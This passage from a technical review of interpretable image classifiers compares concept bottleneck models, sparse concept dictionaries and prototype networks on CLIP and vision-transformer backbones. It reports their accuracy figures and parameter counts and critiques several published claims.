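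PS-CBM beats a linear probe on the same backbone on all 11 datasets, by 2.2 points on average. Yet a linear concept layer followed by a linear class layer is itself a linear classifier on the backbone's features, so it cannot compute anything that a linear probe could not. If PS-CBM's concept layer is linear, as in Srivastava and colleagues' account of these models, its lead must come from better training. One likely source is the concept labels, which contain information from a stronger encoder that is not used to train the probe. The backbone in this comparison is CLIP's ResNet-50, but Zhao and colleagues compute the similarities for the labels with CLIP's stronger ViT-B/16.

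Results on a larger backbone fit this explanation. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, which is stronger than the encoder that supplies the labels, PS-CBM's average lead over the linear probe shrinks to 0.6 points, but accuracy is also higher, at about 87%, which leaves less room for improvement. A clean test would use the same encoder for the labels and the features. Until someone runs it, the comparison of the three sharing strategies is better evidence for partial sharing than the lead over other models, because all three versions can use the same labels from CLIP.

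### Sharing by level and by part

In other recent designs, a concept's level of generality determines which classes share it. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, ask GPT-4 to group the classes into broader categories, such as dogs, and to write one list of concepts for the categories and another for the classes. Concepts in the first list, such as "has fur", describe all dogs, while those in the second describe what distinguishes a border collie from other dogs.

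Each list has its own concept layer and its own classifier. Two additional losses connect them:

- The visual loss compares maps of the image regions that influence the two concept layers, and penalises differences between them. Both layers should look at the dog.
- The semantic loss penalises contradictory predictions, such as "cat" from the upper classifier and "golden retriever" from the lower one.

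Xie and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier sparse CBMs and better ratings from human evaluators. But the lower classifier, which predicts the breed, receives only the lower list of concepts. "Has fur" helps to recognise a dog and influences the choice of breed only indirectly, through the losses during training. If a user corrected "has fur" for one photograph, the predicted breed would not change.

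Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, build the levels into the concept vectors. They start with a trained concept embedding model, which computes new vectors for each image. For a concept such as "contains vegetables", they collect its vectors from all images in which the model detects it. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few entries of a learned dictionary, to find recurring components. Each component becomes a sub-concept, which a person can name, for example "contains onions", after looking at the images in which it is strongest.

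A new model then learns both levels together. It builds the "present" vector of the parent concept by adding up the vectors of its sub-concepts, each multiplied by its probability. There can also be sub-concepts of the parent's absence. The parent's own probability is

p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

where p⁺ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts of its presence and p⁻ the highest among those of its absence. If "contains onions" has a probability of 0.9 and the likeliest sub-concept of absence has 0.2, the probability of vegetables is 0.85. Users can correct either level.

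For birds, this could give all species one "yellow belly" concept with several shades of yellow beneath it, which would answer the objection that a fully shared concept loses detail. But the sub-concepts might be species instead of shades. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found earlier that the vectors for "has white wings" group by species, so an autoencoder looking for structure in these vectors may find "white wings as gulls have them". Hill and colleagues' user study supports the view that people can interpret the sub-concepts, but it doesn't rule out this possibility, because species are also easy to interpret.

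PEEB, a bird classifier that Pham and colleagues presented in 2024, uses the same fixed set of body parts for every species, such as beak, belly and wings, and has a text description of each part for each species. Two species share a concept when their descriptions of a part agree. An object detector adapted from an existing network locates the parts in the photograph. The model then compares each detected part with its description for every species and adds up the matches. A user can change what the model looks for by editing the text. PEEB is less flexible than a concept layer added to an existing backbone because, as Srivastava and colleagues point out, it is tied to its detector and needs its own pretraining to perform best.

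## Reusing concept vectors on new tasks and classes, 2022 to 2026

LaBo, VLG-CBM and PS-CBM need a new concept list and new training for every dataset. If a vector for "striped" represents only stripes, that work is unnecessary, because the same vector should apply to zebras, tigers and tabby cats in any collection of photographs. From 2022, several groups tried to learn such vectors once and reuse them.

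### Borrowing a bank of concepts

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, added concepts to networks that others had already trained. The method needs no concept labels for the images it classifies:

1. Take 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without it, from any dataset that has suitable labels. Compute a concept activation vector from the backbone's features. Repeat this for every concept to build a concept bank.
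2. Score a new image x on concept i by projecting its features f(x) onto the concept vector cᵢ: score = f(x) · cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖².
3. Train a linear layer from the scores to the classes. A penalty of α Σ|w| + (1 − α) Σw² on its weights w drives many of them to zero and keeps the rest small.
4. Optionally, hold all of this fixed and train a second linear layer, the residual, from the features straight to the classes. Add its output to the class scores.

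With features (3, 1) and a concept vector (2, 0), for example, the score in step 2 is 6/4 = 1.5.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the concepts for most of their tests from other datasets. They used 170 concepts for everyday objects from Broden, the collection of outlined images used in Network Dissection. They used eight signs that dermatologists look for in skin lesions, such as a blue-whitish veil, from the Derm7pt dataset. Only the bird model learned its concepts from its own dataset. The table gives accuracy for CIFAR and CUB, mean average precision for COCO-Stuff and the area under the ROC curve for the two skin datasets, all multiplied by 100.

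| Task | Source of concepts | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Broden | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Broden | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| COCO-Stuff, 20 objects | Broden | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| CUB | CUB | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | Derm7pt | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | Derm7pt | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

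The borrowed concepts did well on HAM10000 and poorly on CIFAR-100. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that 170 general concepts cannot separate CIFAR-100's 100 classes. On ISIC, the other skin dataset, guessing would score 50, and the concept model lost more than a quarter of the original network's advantage over guessing. This result does not support their claim that eight concepts match the original network on both skin datasets.

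The residual recovers most of the lost accuracy, as expected of a linear classifier on the backbone's features. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that it mainly changes predictions that were wrong with the concepts alone, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concept bank is too small.

A shared bank also lets a user correct a whole class at once. In one test, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. A user can set the weight connecting "dog" to "table" to zero, and every other class can still use the dog vector. Over ten such cases, zeroing the weight and rescaling the remaining ones raised accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0%. Retraining on images like the test photographs reached 85.9%. With the residual, the same edit raised accuracy only from 65.7% to 71.3%, probably because the residual still carried information about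 dogs.

### When the borrowed images look different

Good accuracy on a new task does not show that the borrowed vectors still represent the same concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, whose true concepts are known. The task was to sort pictures of single objects into 36 classes. They learned the concept vectors from four sets of images, ranging from pictures of the same kind to abstract patterns that shared only the concept, such as a field of stripes.

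They then put two classifiers on top of the concept scores. One learned from the scores in the usual way. The other applied the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes, so it could succeed only if each score measured the concept it was named after.

| Source of concept vectors | Concept accuracy on source images (%) | Concept accuracy on the task (%) | Learned classifier (%) | Correct rule (%) |
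|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of picture | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Abstract patterns | 98 | 77 | 100 | 21 |

The vectors from abstract patterns recognised their concepts almost perfectly in other abstract patterns but were wrong on nearly a quarter of the labels in the new pictures. These errors did not show at all in the learned classifier's results, because it could use a "striped" score that differed reliably between classes, whether or not the score indicated stripes. Schmalwasser and colleagues also found that on CIFAR-100 named concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions, much as Yan and colleagues had found with random words.

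They also propose a warning sign that requires no concept labels for the new task. They train a simple classifier to distinguish the features of the source images from those of the task images, and use its error rate ε to calculate a distance of about 2(1 − 2ε). The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance (ε = 0.5) and 1.8 if it is wrong 5% of the time. Across the four sets of images, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the concept vectors' errors after transfer. Simple shapes on a white background are very different from photographs, so the drop to 21% is weak evidence of how badly Broden's concepts transfer to CIFAR. But the test of Yuksekgonul and colleagues could not have detected such a failure, because they trained a new classifier for every task.

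### Describing an image with a few words

CLIP offers a way around the borrowed images, since its text encoder turns any word into a vector. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, built one dictionary for all tasks from the 10,000 commonest single words and 5,000 commonest two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions. SpLiCE then looks for a few words whose vectors add up to the image's vector. It needs no training, but it has to solve a small optimisation problem for every image:

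minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σw, with no weight below zero

Here z is the image's CLIP vector, the columns of C are the word vectors, and w lists the weight of each word. The first term measures the difference between z and the weighted sum of the word vectors, and the second adds a penalty for each weight. Image vectors and word vectors occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from z and the average word vector from each word vector.

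In this invented example, a photograph of a canary on a branch has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0.05), and λ is 0.1.

| Word | Vector | Weight without "canary" in the dictionary | Weight with "canary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 0 |
| Yellow | (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Branch | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Canary | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | – | 0.9 |
| Total cost | | 0.263 | 0.193 |

The first three vectors are perpendicular, so each weight is the matching entry of z minus λ, or zero if that would be negative. "Branch" gets a weight of zero because its entry is smaller than λ. If the dictionary also contains "canary", that one word reproduces the image with a smaller penalty than two words do, so the explanation for classifying the bird as a canary is just the word "canary".

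Bhalla and colleagues ran into this problem on ImageNet, where many of the animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, cannot be described in one or two common words. Accuracy rose considerably when they added the class names to the dictionary. But a class name is a concept that by definition belongs to one class, and it explains nothing about the bird.

SpLiCE usually describes an image with 5 to 20 words. CLIP can classify images zero-shot by comparing them with the vectors of class names. With 20 to 35 words, the accuracy of this method fell from 67% to 66% on a collection of scenes and from 92% to 83% on the Pascal photographs of everyday objects. With 512 words, one for each number in the CLIP vector, accuracy did not fall. Users can also remove particular words from a description. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in photographs of faces,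 accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell by only one point.

### Concepts found first and named afterwards

A word dictionary may contain words for things that CLIP cannot recognise and lack words for things that it can. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, therefore reversed the order in their model, DN-CBM. A sparse autoencoder first finds recurring components in CLIP's image vectors, and only then does each component get a name. The autoencoder turns an image vector a into a longer list of strengths h, most of them zero, and rebuilds a from them. Training minimises

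‖â − a‖² + λ Σh

where â is the rebuilt vector. Each strength multiplies one learned dictionary vector, and â is the sum of the results. For CLIP's ResNet-50, the autoencoder has 8,192 components for 1,024 features. Rao and colleagues trained it on about three million captioned web images without using any labels.

The method names each component after whichever of the 20,000 most common English words has the CLIP vector closest to the component's dictionary vector. The names depend heavily on this vocabulary. The method named two components "bridge", but when Rao and colleagues added more specific phrases, one became "arch bridge" and the other "suspension bridge". When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities known for such bridges. In a study with 22 participants, people found the images for a component more consistent than those for CLIP's original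 features, but components whose vectors were far from any word often had no recognisable meaning.

After this single round of training, Rao and colleagues used the same 8,192 components for four datasets and trained only a new linear layer for each. With the ResNet-50, DN-CBM reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear probe on the same encoder. On the scene collection Places365, DN-CBM reached 53.5% and the probe 53.4%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, where DN-CBM reached 67.5% and the probe 70.3%, but choosing an autoencoder specifically for that dataset reduced it to about one percentage point.

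These are the best results for a truly reusable set of concepts, but the dictionary has eight times as many components as there are features, so, as with random words, high accuracy does not show that the names are right. The results on birds make this clearer. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the dictionary contains no fine concepts such as the body parts of birds, yet DN-CBM still identified 68.4% of CUB photographs in a later comparison, 3.8 points below a linear probe. It must therefore have used something other than named body parts to tell the species apart.

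In an experiment by Rao and colleagues, the training photographs showed every landbird on land and every waterbird on water. They limited the model to five components per class and then deleted those that did not refer to birds, such as "forest" and "beach". Accuracy on landbirds over water rose from 71.3% to 86.6%. The remaining components were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks", so the explanation had changed from the background to other kinds of bird, not to parts of the bird in the picture.

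Prototypes could also form a reusable bank, as in Song and colleagues' ProtoSSL. The method was tested on heart recordings and audio, so the results do not show whether it works for images.

### Few concepts per class or few per image

A sparse model may give each class only a few nonzero weights, which is what Srivastava and colleagues' NEC counts, or it may describe each image with only a few concepts. The difference matters more when many classes share one dictionary. Research on selective CBMs in 2025 found that models that are sparse for each class can still use about 90% of all concepts. For example, if each of 200 species is assigned five concepts at random from a pool of 400, the chance that a particular concept goes unused is (1 − 5/400)²⁰⁰, or about 8%, so the classes together would use about 92% of the pool on average. A user can check the kingbird's five concepts quickly, but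 may need almost the entire list to see why the model chose the kingbird over the other 199 species.

SpLiCE limits the number of concepts per image instead. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, aim for the same kind of sparsity with PCBM-ReD, which combines an autoencoder with descriptions from language models:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the CLIP vectors of the dataset's own images.
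2. For each component, have a vision-language model describe the 20 images in which it is strongest. A second language model summarises the descriptions as candidate concepts and rates each one from 1 to 10. Keep those rated above 6.
3. Add concepts one at a time, choosing whichever lets the text vectors reproduce the image vectors best. Skip any concept whose vector is a combination of those already chosen.
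4. Rebuild each image vector from the chosen text vectors by orthogonal matching pursuit. This procedure repeatedly picks the concept closest to whatever is still unexplained, refits all the weights and subtracts the result.
5. Discard the unexplained remainder and train a linear layer on the rebuilt vectors.

Gong and colleagues compared the result with a linear probe and with DN-CBM, using CLIP's ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent.

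| Model | Dictionary | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | None | 88.8 | 70.1 | 72.1 |
| PCBM-ReD | New for each dataset | 88.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |
| DN-CBM | One for all datasets | 87.6 | 67.5 | 68.4 |

With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for the linear probe. The method is easy to apply to new datasets, but it finds a new set of concepts for each one. The concepts also depend on the encoder, since accuracy fell when Gong and colleagues used concepts found in one encoder to build a model for another.

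The method nearly matches the probe because it uses so many concepts to describe each image. In step 4, Gong and colleagues searched for the best number of concepts per image, starting from 650. Vectors in the ViT-L/14's joint space for images and text have 768 numbers, so step 3 can choose at most 768 concepts before any more are redundant. With 650 or more, the rebuilt vector is almost the same as the original, and the description of an image is hardly sparse. The 39 volunteers who rated the explanations saw only the top concepts for each image, not the several hundred others that also contributed. In a separate test, which gives a fairer picture of how well a short list works, average accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB levelled off at a dictionary of about 300 concepts, and even 50 gave reasonable results.

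### A dictionary arranged as a tree

Ordinary sparse coding treats all words alike, so it may describe a cat as "animal" and "vehicle" at once. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, arrange the dictionary as a tree that runs from general categories to specific ones. Each entry is the difference between the vector of a category and that of its parent. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "bird" is (1, 0.5, 0) and "canary" is (1, 0.5, 0.3). The dictionary then contains

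- animal: (1, 0, 0)
- bird − animal: (0, 0.5, 0)
- canary − bird: (0, 0, 0.3)

and the canary is the sum of all three. The method searches for a path from the top of the tree to one class, which excludes "vehicle" once it has chosen "animal". This also prevents the one-word explanation in the SpLiCE example, because "canary" is no longer an entry of its own.

The construction works best if each difference is perpendicular to the parent's vector, as it is here, because making a category more specific then leaves the general part unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a tree with L levels and b branches at each point needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions to satisfy their conditions. For WordNet, a large database of word meanings, that is 14 + 25 − 1 = 38, far fewer than CLIP's 768. They report that the method recovers the correct concepts more reliably than ordinary sparse coding, with competitive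 accuracy, and is more accurate than other interpretable models when training images are few.

The tree determines which classes share an entry. All birds share "bird − animal", but only canaries have "canary − bird". A property shared by classes on different branches has no entry of its own. The kingbird and the two warblers are on different branches, so their yellow bellies would be part of three separate differences. ProtoTree has the same duplication. The last difference on a class's path also has no ready-made name. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that "polar bear − bear" might represent white fur, but it contains everything that CLIP associates with polar bears and not with other bears.

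### Classes without training images

The most demanding kind of reuse is to recognise a class for which the model has no training images. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, presented a method for this in 2026 called EZPC. It starts from the text vectors of several thousand phrases that GPT-3 wrote for Label-free CBM, and adjusts them during training. The model scores both the image and the name of each class on every concept, multiplies the two scores and adds up the products:

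class score = Σ (v · aⱼ)(t · aⱼ)

Here v is the image's CLIP vector, t is the text vector of the class name, and aⱼ is the vector of concept j. If an image and the name "indigo bunting" both score highly on "a blue body", that concept contributes a large product. Because t is computed from the class name alone, a new class can be added by supplying its name.

The loss has two parts. One keeps each concept vector close to the text vector of its phrase. The other, weighted by λ, penalises differences between the model's class probabilities and CLIP's. Ozdemir and colleagues trained on 80% of the classes in each dataset and tested with all class names available. The table gives accuracy in percent with CLIP's ResNet-50. Z-CBM, another zero-shot model, rebuilds each image vector from a large bank of concepts.

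| Model | CUB, training classes | CUB, new classes | ImageNet, training classes | ImageNet, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 46.8 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 |
| EZPC | 45.7 | 47.3 | 46.8 | 49.4 |
| Z-CBM | 18.3 | 19.5 | 43.9 | 48.6 |
| SpLiCE | 10.0 | 5.3 | 27.5 | 33.1 |

EZPC scores close to CLIP on birds and about five points below it on ImageNet. It also transfers between datasets. After training on 100 ImageNet classes, it identified 46.1% of CUB photographs, compared with 47.1% for CLIP. EZPC adds about 0.1 milliseconds per image to CLIP's 5.8 milliseconds, while SpLiCE takes 339 milliseconds in total.

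The transfer comes mainly from CLIP. Both models do slightly better on the new classes than on the training classes, which suggests that the new classes are easier and that EZPC learned little about particular classes. These classes are also new only to the concept vectors, since CLIP may have seen many captioned photographs of the same species.

The formula explains why the concepts need not contribute anything. Take the two meaningless vectors from the earlier example, "teapot" (1, 1) and "Tuesday" (1, −1). The class score is then

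(v₁ + v₂)(t₁ + t₂) + (v₁ − v₂)(t₁ − t₂) = 2(v₁t₁ + v₂t₂)

This is exactly twice CLIP's own score, so the predictions match CLIP's for any image and any class name. Several thousand vectors spread evenly across all directions have nearly the same effect, whatever phrases they are paired with.

Ozdemir and colleagues' results for different values of λ fit this account. In a test on 20 new ImageNet classes, CLIP scored 85.5%. EZPC scored only 50.8% with λ at 0.01, which holds the vectors closest to their phrases, and 85.1% with λ at 1. Raising λ from 1 to 100 barely changed the accuracy, which rose to 85.7%, but it greatly changed the explanations. At 1, most of the top concepts for a photograph of an indigo bunting described a small blue bird. At 100, the strongest concept was "a whiptail lizard", and the top ten also included a radiator cap and a corset. Even at 1, some concepts come from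 the class name and not the picture, such as a hammock and a paddleboard for a photograph of the sea.

Lampert and colleagues' 2009 method faced a harder test because its only information about a new animal was a list of attributes. A comparable test of EZPC would withhold the class name and supply only the concepts, so that an accurate prediction would have to come from the concepts.

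## Parameter counts and accuracy on large backbones, 2022 to 2026

SpLiCE, DN-CBM and EZPC compare concepts with a single vector for the whole image, so their scores do not show where a concept appears. Other models compare concepts with the separate patches inside a vision transformer, the type of network behind most large image encoders. Hong and colleagues released their Bi-ICE model in November 2024 and revised the paper in December 2025. They argue that sharing concepts is especially valuable on such backbones, and claim that a small set of concept vectors for all classes needs far fewer parameters than separate prototypes for each class. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, including network weights and the entries of concept vectors.

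### Attaching concepts to image patches

A vision transformer, or ViT, typically cuts a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 14 × 14 grid and turns each of the 196 patches into a vector. A series of blocks then refines these vectors, and in each block an attention mechanism adds a weighted mix of information from the other patches to each patch's vector. Most ViTs also have one extra vector that summarises the whole image. ViT-T, the smallest version that Hong and colleagues use, has vectors of 192 numbers and 5.7 million parameters. ViT-S has vectors of 384 numbers and about 22 million parameters, and ViT-L has vectors of 1,024 numbers and 307 million parameters.

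Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, replaced the last layer of such a network with a module that learns one vector for each concept. The module compares every patch p with every concept c:

α(p, c) = exp(qₚ · k꜀ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₚ · kⱼ / √d)

Here qₚ and k꜀ are the patch and concept vectors after a linear transformation, and d is their length. The values for one patch add up to 1, so the concepts compete for it. The score of class i is then

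class score = Σ γ꜀ · β(c, i), summed over all concepts

where γ꜀ is the average of α(p, c) over all patches, and β(c, i) is a weight that stays the same for every image. Although each concept has a vector, the image influences the class only through one number per concept, as in an ordinary CBM. Rigotti and colleagues prove that setting γ꜀ to zero always lowers the probability of the class that the concept supports most.

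For CUB, the model used 108 concepts, and its attention was trained to match concept labels and the annotated positions of the parts. Accuracy was 88.0% with these labels and 76.9% without them, a gain of 11.1 points. The paper's text gives the gain as 8.2 points, but by either figure the concept layer needed the extra labels to do well.

Attention between patches creates a problem for prototypes, because a patch's vector can contain information from anywhere in the picture. In *ProtoPFormer* (2022), Xue, Huang and colleagues found that prototypes in a ProtoPNet with a ViT backbone often respond to the background. Their model adds whole-object prototypes to direct the part prototypes toward the foreground, and trains the part prototypes to concentrate on particular parts. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) introduces ProtoViT, which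 uses the ViT variants DeiT and CaiT as backbones and was more accurate than the same backbones without prototypes.

Zhu and colleagues do not train their prototypes by gradient descent. They obtain them by clustering the features of DINO and DINOv2, two families of ViTs that learned from images without labels:

1. Run the training photographs of one class through the frozen encoder and discard the background patches.
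2. Assign each remaining patch to one of the class's prototypes, usually three or five, so that every prototype receives about the same number of patches.
3. Move each prototype slightly toward the average of its patches.
4. After finding all prototypes, hold them fixed, insert one new block into the encoder and train it to classify the images while keeping patches close to their prototypes.

The rule of equal numbers in step 2 keeps the prototypes of a species from all settling on the wing. With DINOv2, accuracy on CUB was 78.0% before step 4 and 91.0% after it. Without the constraints on the assignment, accuracy was only 9.3%.

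### What Bi-ICE's class layer receives

ProtoPFormer, ProtoViT and Zhu and colleagues' model all give each class its own prototypes. Bi-ICE shares its concept vectors among all classes and adapts them to each image. Its design follows *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023), an earlier model from some of the same researchers, which also extracts concept vectors specific to the input. Hong and colleagues describe these steps:

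1. Start with the same learned concept vectors for every image.
2. Compare each concept with each patch. The scores of one patch add up to 1 over all concepts.
3. For each concept, compute a weighted average of the patch features, so that patches with high scores count for most.
4. Merge this average into the concept vector with a gated recurrent unit, a small network that calculates how much of the old vector to keep.
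5. Compare the patches with the updated concept vectors. Replace each patch's vector with a mix of the concept vectors, weighted by the new scores.
6. Average the results over all patches and apply a linear layer to obtain the class scores.

Information therefore moves in both directions, from the patches to the concepts in steps 2 to 4 and back to the patches in step 5. The score of class i is

class score = Σ sₖ · (v(ζₖ) · Pᵢ), summed over all concepts

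where sₖ is the average score of concept k in step 5, ζₖ is its updated vector, v is a linear transformation and Pᵢ is the list of weights for class i. The formula looks like the one for the Concept Transformer, but the part in brackets is no longer a fixed weight, because ζₖ has absorbed features of the image.

Suppose "yellow belly" has an average score of 0.4 in both a kingbird photograph and a warbler photograph, and the class weights for kingbird are (2, 4). With a fixed concept vector of (1, 0), the concept adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the kingbird score in both photographs. If the updated vector is (1, 0.5) in the kingbird photograph and (1, −0.5) in the warbler photograph, the concept adds 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 to the kingbird score in the first and 0.4 × 0 = 0 in the second. The concept then separates the two species even though its average score is the same in both photographs.

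The class layer receives the sum of the updated concept vectors, each weighted by its score. With ViT-L, this sum is a single vector of 1,024 numbers. If the model had only one concept, every patch would have a score of 1 for it, and the updated vector would contain an average of the whole image, much like the input to the class layer of an ordinary ViT. Such a model could be nearly as accurate as its backbone, even though its only concept score would be the same for every image.

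The published equation for step 5 normalises the scores over patches instead of concepts. Every concept would then have the same average score in every image, so all the information about the class would have to come from the updated vectors. The equation is probably a misprint, because in one example a patch on a cormorant's leg scores 0.66 for black legs and 0.31 for grey legs, which fits scores that add up to 1 over the concepts.

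### What prototypes cost

The number of parameters in class-owned prototypes is the number of classes × prototypes per class × vector length. With ten prototypes per class and ViT-L's vector length of 1,024, that is 200 × 10 × 1,024 = 2.05 million for CUB and 1,000 × 10 × 1,024 = 10.24 million for ImageNet, or 0.7% and 3.3% of ViT-L's 307 million parameters. The table compares these counts, in millions, with those for a common pool of 150 vectors of the same length.

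| Cost | CUB: ten per class | CUB: 150 shared | ImageNet: ten per class | ImageNet: 150 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the concept vectors | 2.05 | 0.15 | 10.24 | 0.15 |
| Weights from every concept to every class | 0.40 | 0.03 | 10.00 | 0.15 |
| Scores for all patches of one image | 0.39 | 0.03 | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| Multiplications to compute these scores | 401 | 30 | 2,007 | 30 |

ProtoPNet's class layer connects every prototype to every class, so its size grows with the square of the number of classes. On ImageNet, such a layer has 10 million weights, almost as many parameters as the prototypes. Zhu and colleagues connect each prototype only to its own class, which would reduce the number of weights to 10,000.

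Computation grows in proportion to the number of vectors. ViT-L applies most of its weights to each of the 196 patches, which takes about 60 billion multiplications per image. Comparing the patches with class-owned prototypes adds 0.7% to this for CUB and 3.3% for ImageNet.

Training also needs memory for intermediate results. At four bytes per number, the 1.96 million patch scores take 7.8 megabytes per image, or 0.5 gigabytes for a batch of 64. AdamW, the optimiser Hong and colleagues use, keeps about four numbers per parameter, so the prototypes and the full class layer for ImageNet take another 0.3 gigabytes. ViT-L's parameters need 4.9 gigabytes on the same basis. The graphics card in their experiments has 12 gigabytes of memory.

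Hong and colleagues compared Bi-ICE with prototype networks on CUB and on 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 images, but not on larger datasets such as ImageNet, where they consider prototypes impractical. These figures do not support that view for ten prototypes per class. The argument is stronger for 50 per class, which they suggest would match Bi-ICE's 50 shared concepts. A prototype network for ImageNet would then need 51 million parameters for the prototypes, 50 million class weights and about 4 gigabytes of extra memory for training. But the two models would not be equivalent, because the prototype network would have 50,000 different vectors and Bi-ICE only 50.

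### Bi-ICE's own parameter count

Bi-ICE needs few parameters for its concept vectors because classes share them. With ViT-L, its 108 concepts for CUB take 110,592 parameters. The complete model, however, has 329 million parameters, about 22 million more than the backbone. The additional parameters are nine times as many as 2,000 class-owned prototypes with a full class layer would require.

Nearly all of the extra parameters are in the components that exchange information between patches and concepts. If each vector has D numbers, each linear transformation in these components needs D² weights. Steps 2 and 3 together use three transformations, step 5 uses another three, and a standard gated recurrent unit has the equivalent of six. The total is 12D² weights, the same as in one transformer block.

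For ImageNet with ViT-S, D is 384, so the count is:

- exchange between patches and concepts: 12 × 384² = 1,769,472
- 150 concept vectors: 150 × 384 = 57,600
- class layer: 1,000 × 384 = 384,000

The sum is 2.2 million, which matches the difference between Bi-ICE's 23.9 million parameters and the backbone's 21.7 million. The concept vectors make up less than 3% of this total. For CUB, the model handles properties of the whole bird, such as its size, separately from properties of its parts, and the reported totals suggest that it has two copies of the added components. The table compares the number of added parameters, in millions, with the number needed for ten prototypes per class at the same vector length.

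| Dataset and backbone | Bi-ICE adds | Class-owned prototypes | Prototypes and full class layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ViT-L | 22 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| CUB, ViT-S | 3.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, ViT-S | 2.2 | 3.8 | 13.8 |

The claim of far fewer parameters is therefore wrong for both CUB models and right for the ImageNet model. With N classes, K shared concepts and one copy of the machinery, Bi-ICE is smaller than ten class-owned prototypes per class if

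10ND > 12D² + KD + ND, or 9N > 12D + K

With 150 concepts, sharing them across classes saves parameters when there are more than 528 classes with ViT-S, or more than 1,382 with ViT-L. Both thresholds are calculated by counting only the connections between each prototype and its own class, and would be lower with a full class layer for the prototypes.

A model that shares fixed vectors without such components needs far fewer classes to save parameters. The saving matters mainly when the backbone is small and there are many classes. On ImageNet with ViT-T, ten separate prototypes for each class would take 1.9 million parameters, a third as many as the backbone, and a fully connected layer from prototypes to classes would be larger than the backbone. On CUB with ViT-L, removing all the prototypes would reduce the model's size by less than 1%.

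To learn which classes share a prototype, ProtoPool stores an additional 202 numbers for each of its 2,000 slots during training, or 404,000 in total. Once the assignment is settled, it needs only one index per slot.

### The size of a vector-valued concept

The class layer can also add the most parameters when each concept passes a whole vector to it. *ViP-CBM* (Qi, Wang and Zhao, 2025) is designed to reduce this number. It learns one vector of 32 numbers for each of CUB's 112 concepts and uses the same vectors for all images and classes. The backbone turns each photograph into a table of 12 × 32 numbers. The model multiplies this table by a concept's vector and applies a simple nonlinear step, which gives 12 numbers for that concept. It counts the concept as present if these numbers lie closer to one learned point than to another, and it uses the same two points for all concepts.

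The class layer receives each concept's 12 numbers instead of the probability that the concept is present. It therefore has 112 × 12 × 200 weights and one constant per class, 269,000 parameters in all. The table compares ViP-CBM with three other fully shared models on the same ResNet-34. ProbCBM also represents concepts as vectors. The totals exclude the backbone.

| Model | Numbers per concept | Class layer | All added parameters | CUB accuracy (%) |
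|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 1 | 22,600 | 254,296 | 72.0 |
| ViP-CBM | 12 | 269,000 | 289,625 | 71.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 32 | 717,000 | 744,681 | 71.9 |
| ProbCBM | 32 | 717,000 | 746,185 | 72.7 |

ViP-CBM adds 61% fewer parameters than the concept embedding model, and 98% of this reduction comes from passing 12 numbers per concept to the class layer instead of 32. Sharing concepts across classes does not explain the reduction, because all four models do this. The reduction made no practical difference in this experiment. Every model used 5,826 megabytes of graphics memory and took about 15 seconds per pass through the training data, because the backbone, with about 21 million parameters, accounted for most of the memory and time.

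Longer vectors helped little on CUB. The ordinary CBM, with one number per concept, was about as accurate as the others, and doubling ViP-CBM's 12 numbers to 24 changed its accuracy from 71.8% to 71.6% in a separate test. Vectors helped slightly more on a celebrity-face dataset with only six concepts, where ViP-CBM reached 37.3% accuracy and the CBM reached 36.1%. Qi and colleagues also found that corrections improved the ordinary CBM more than they improved any vector model on all three of their datasets.

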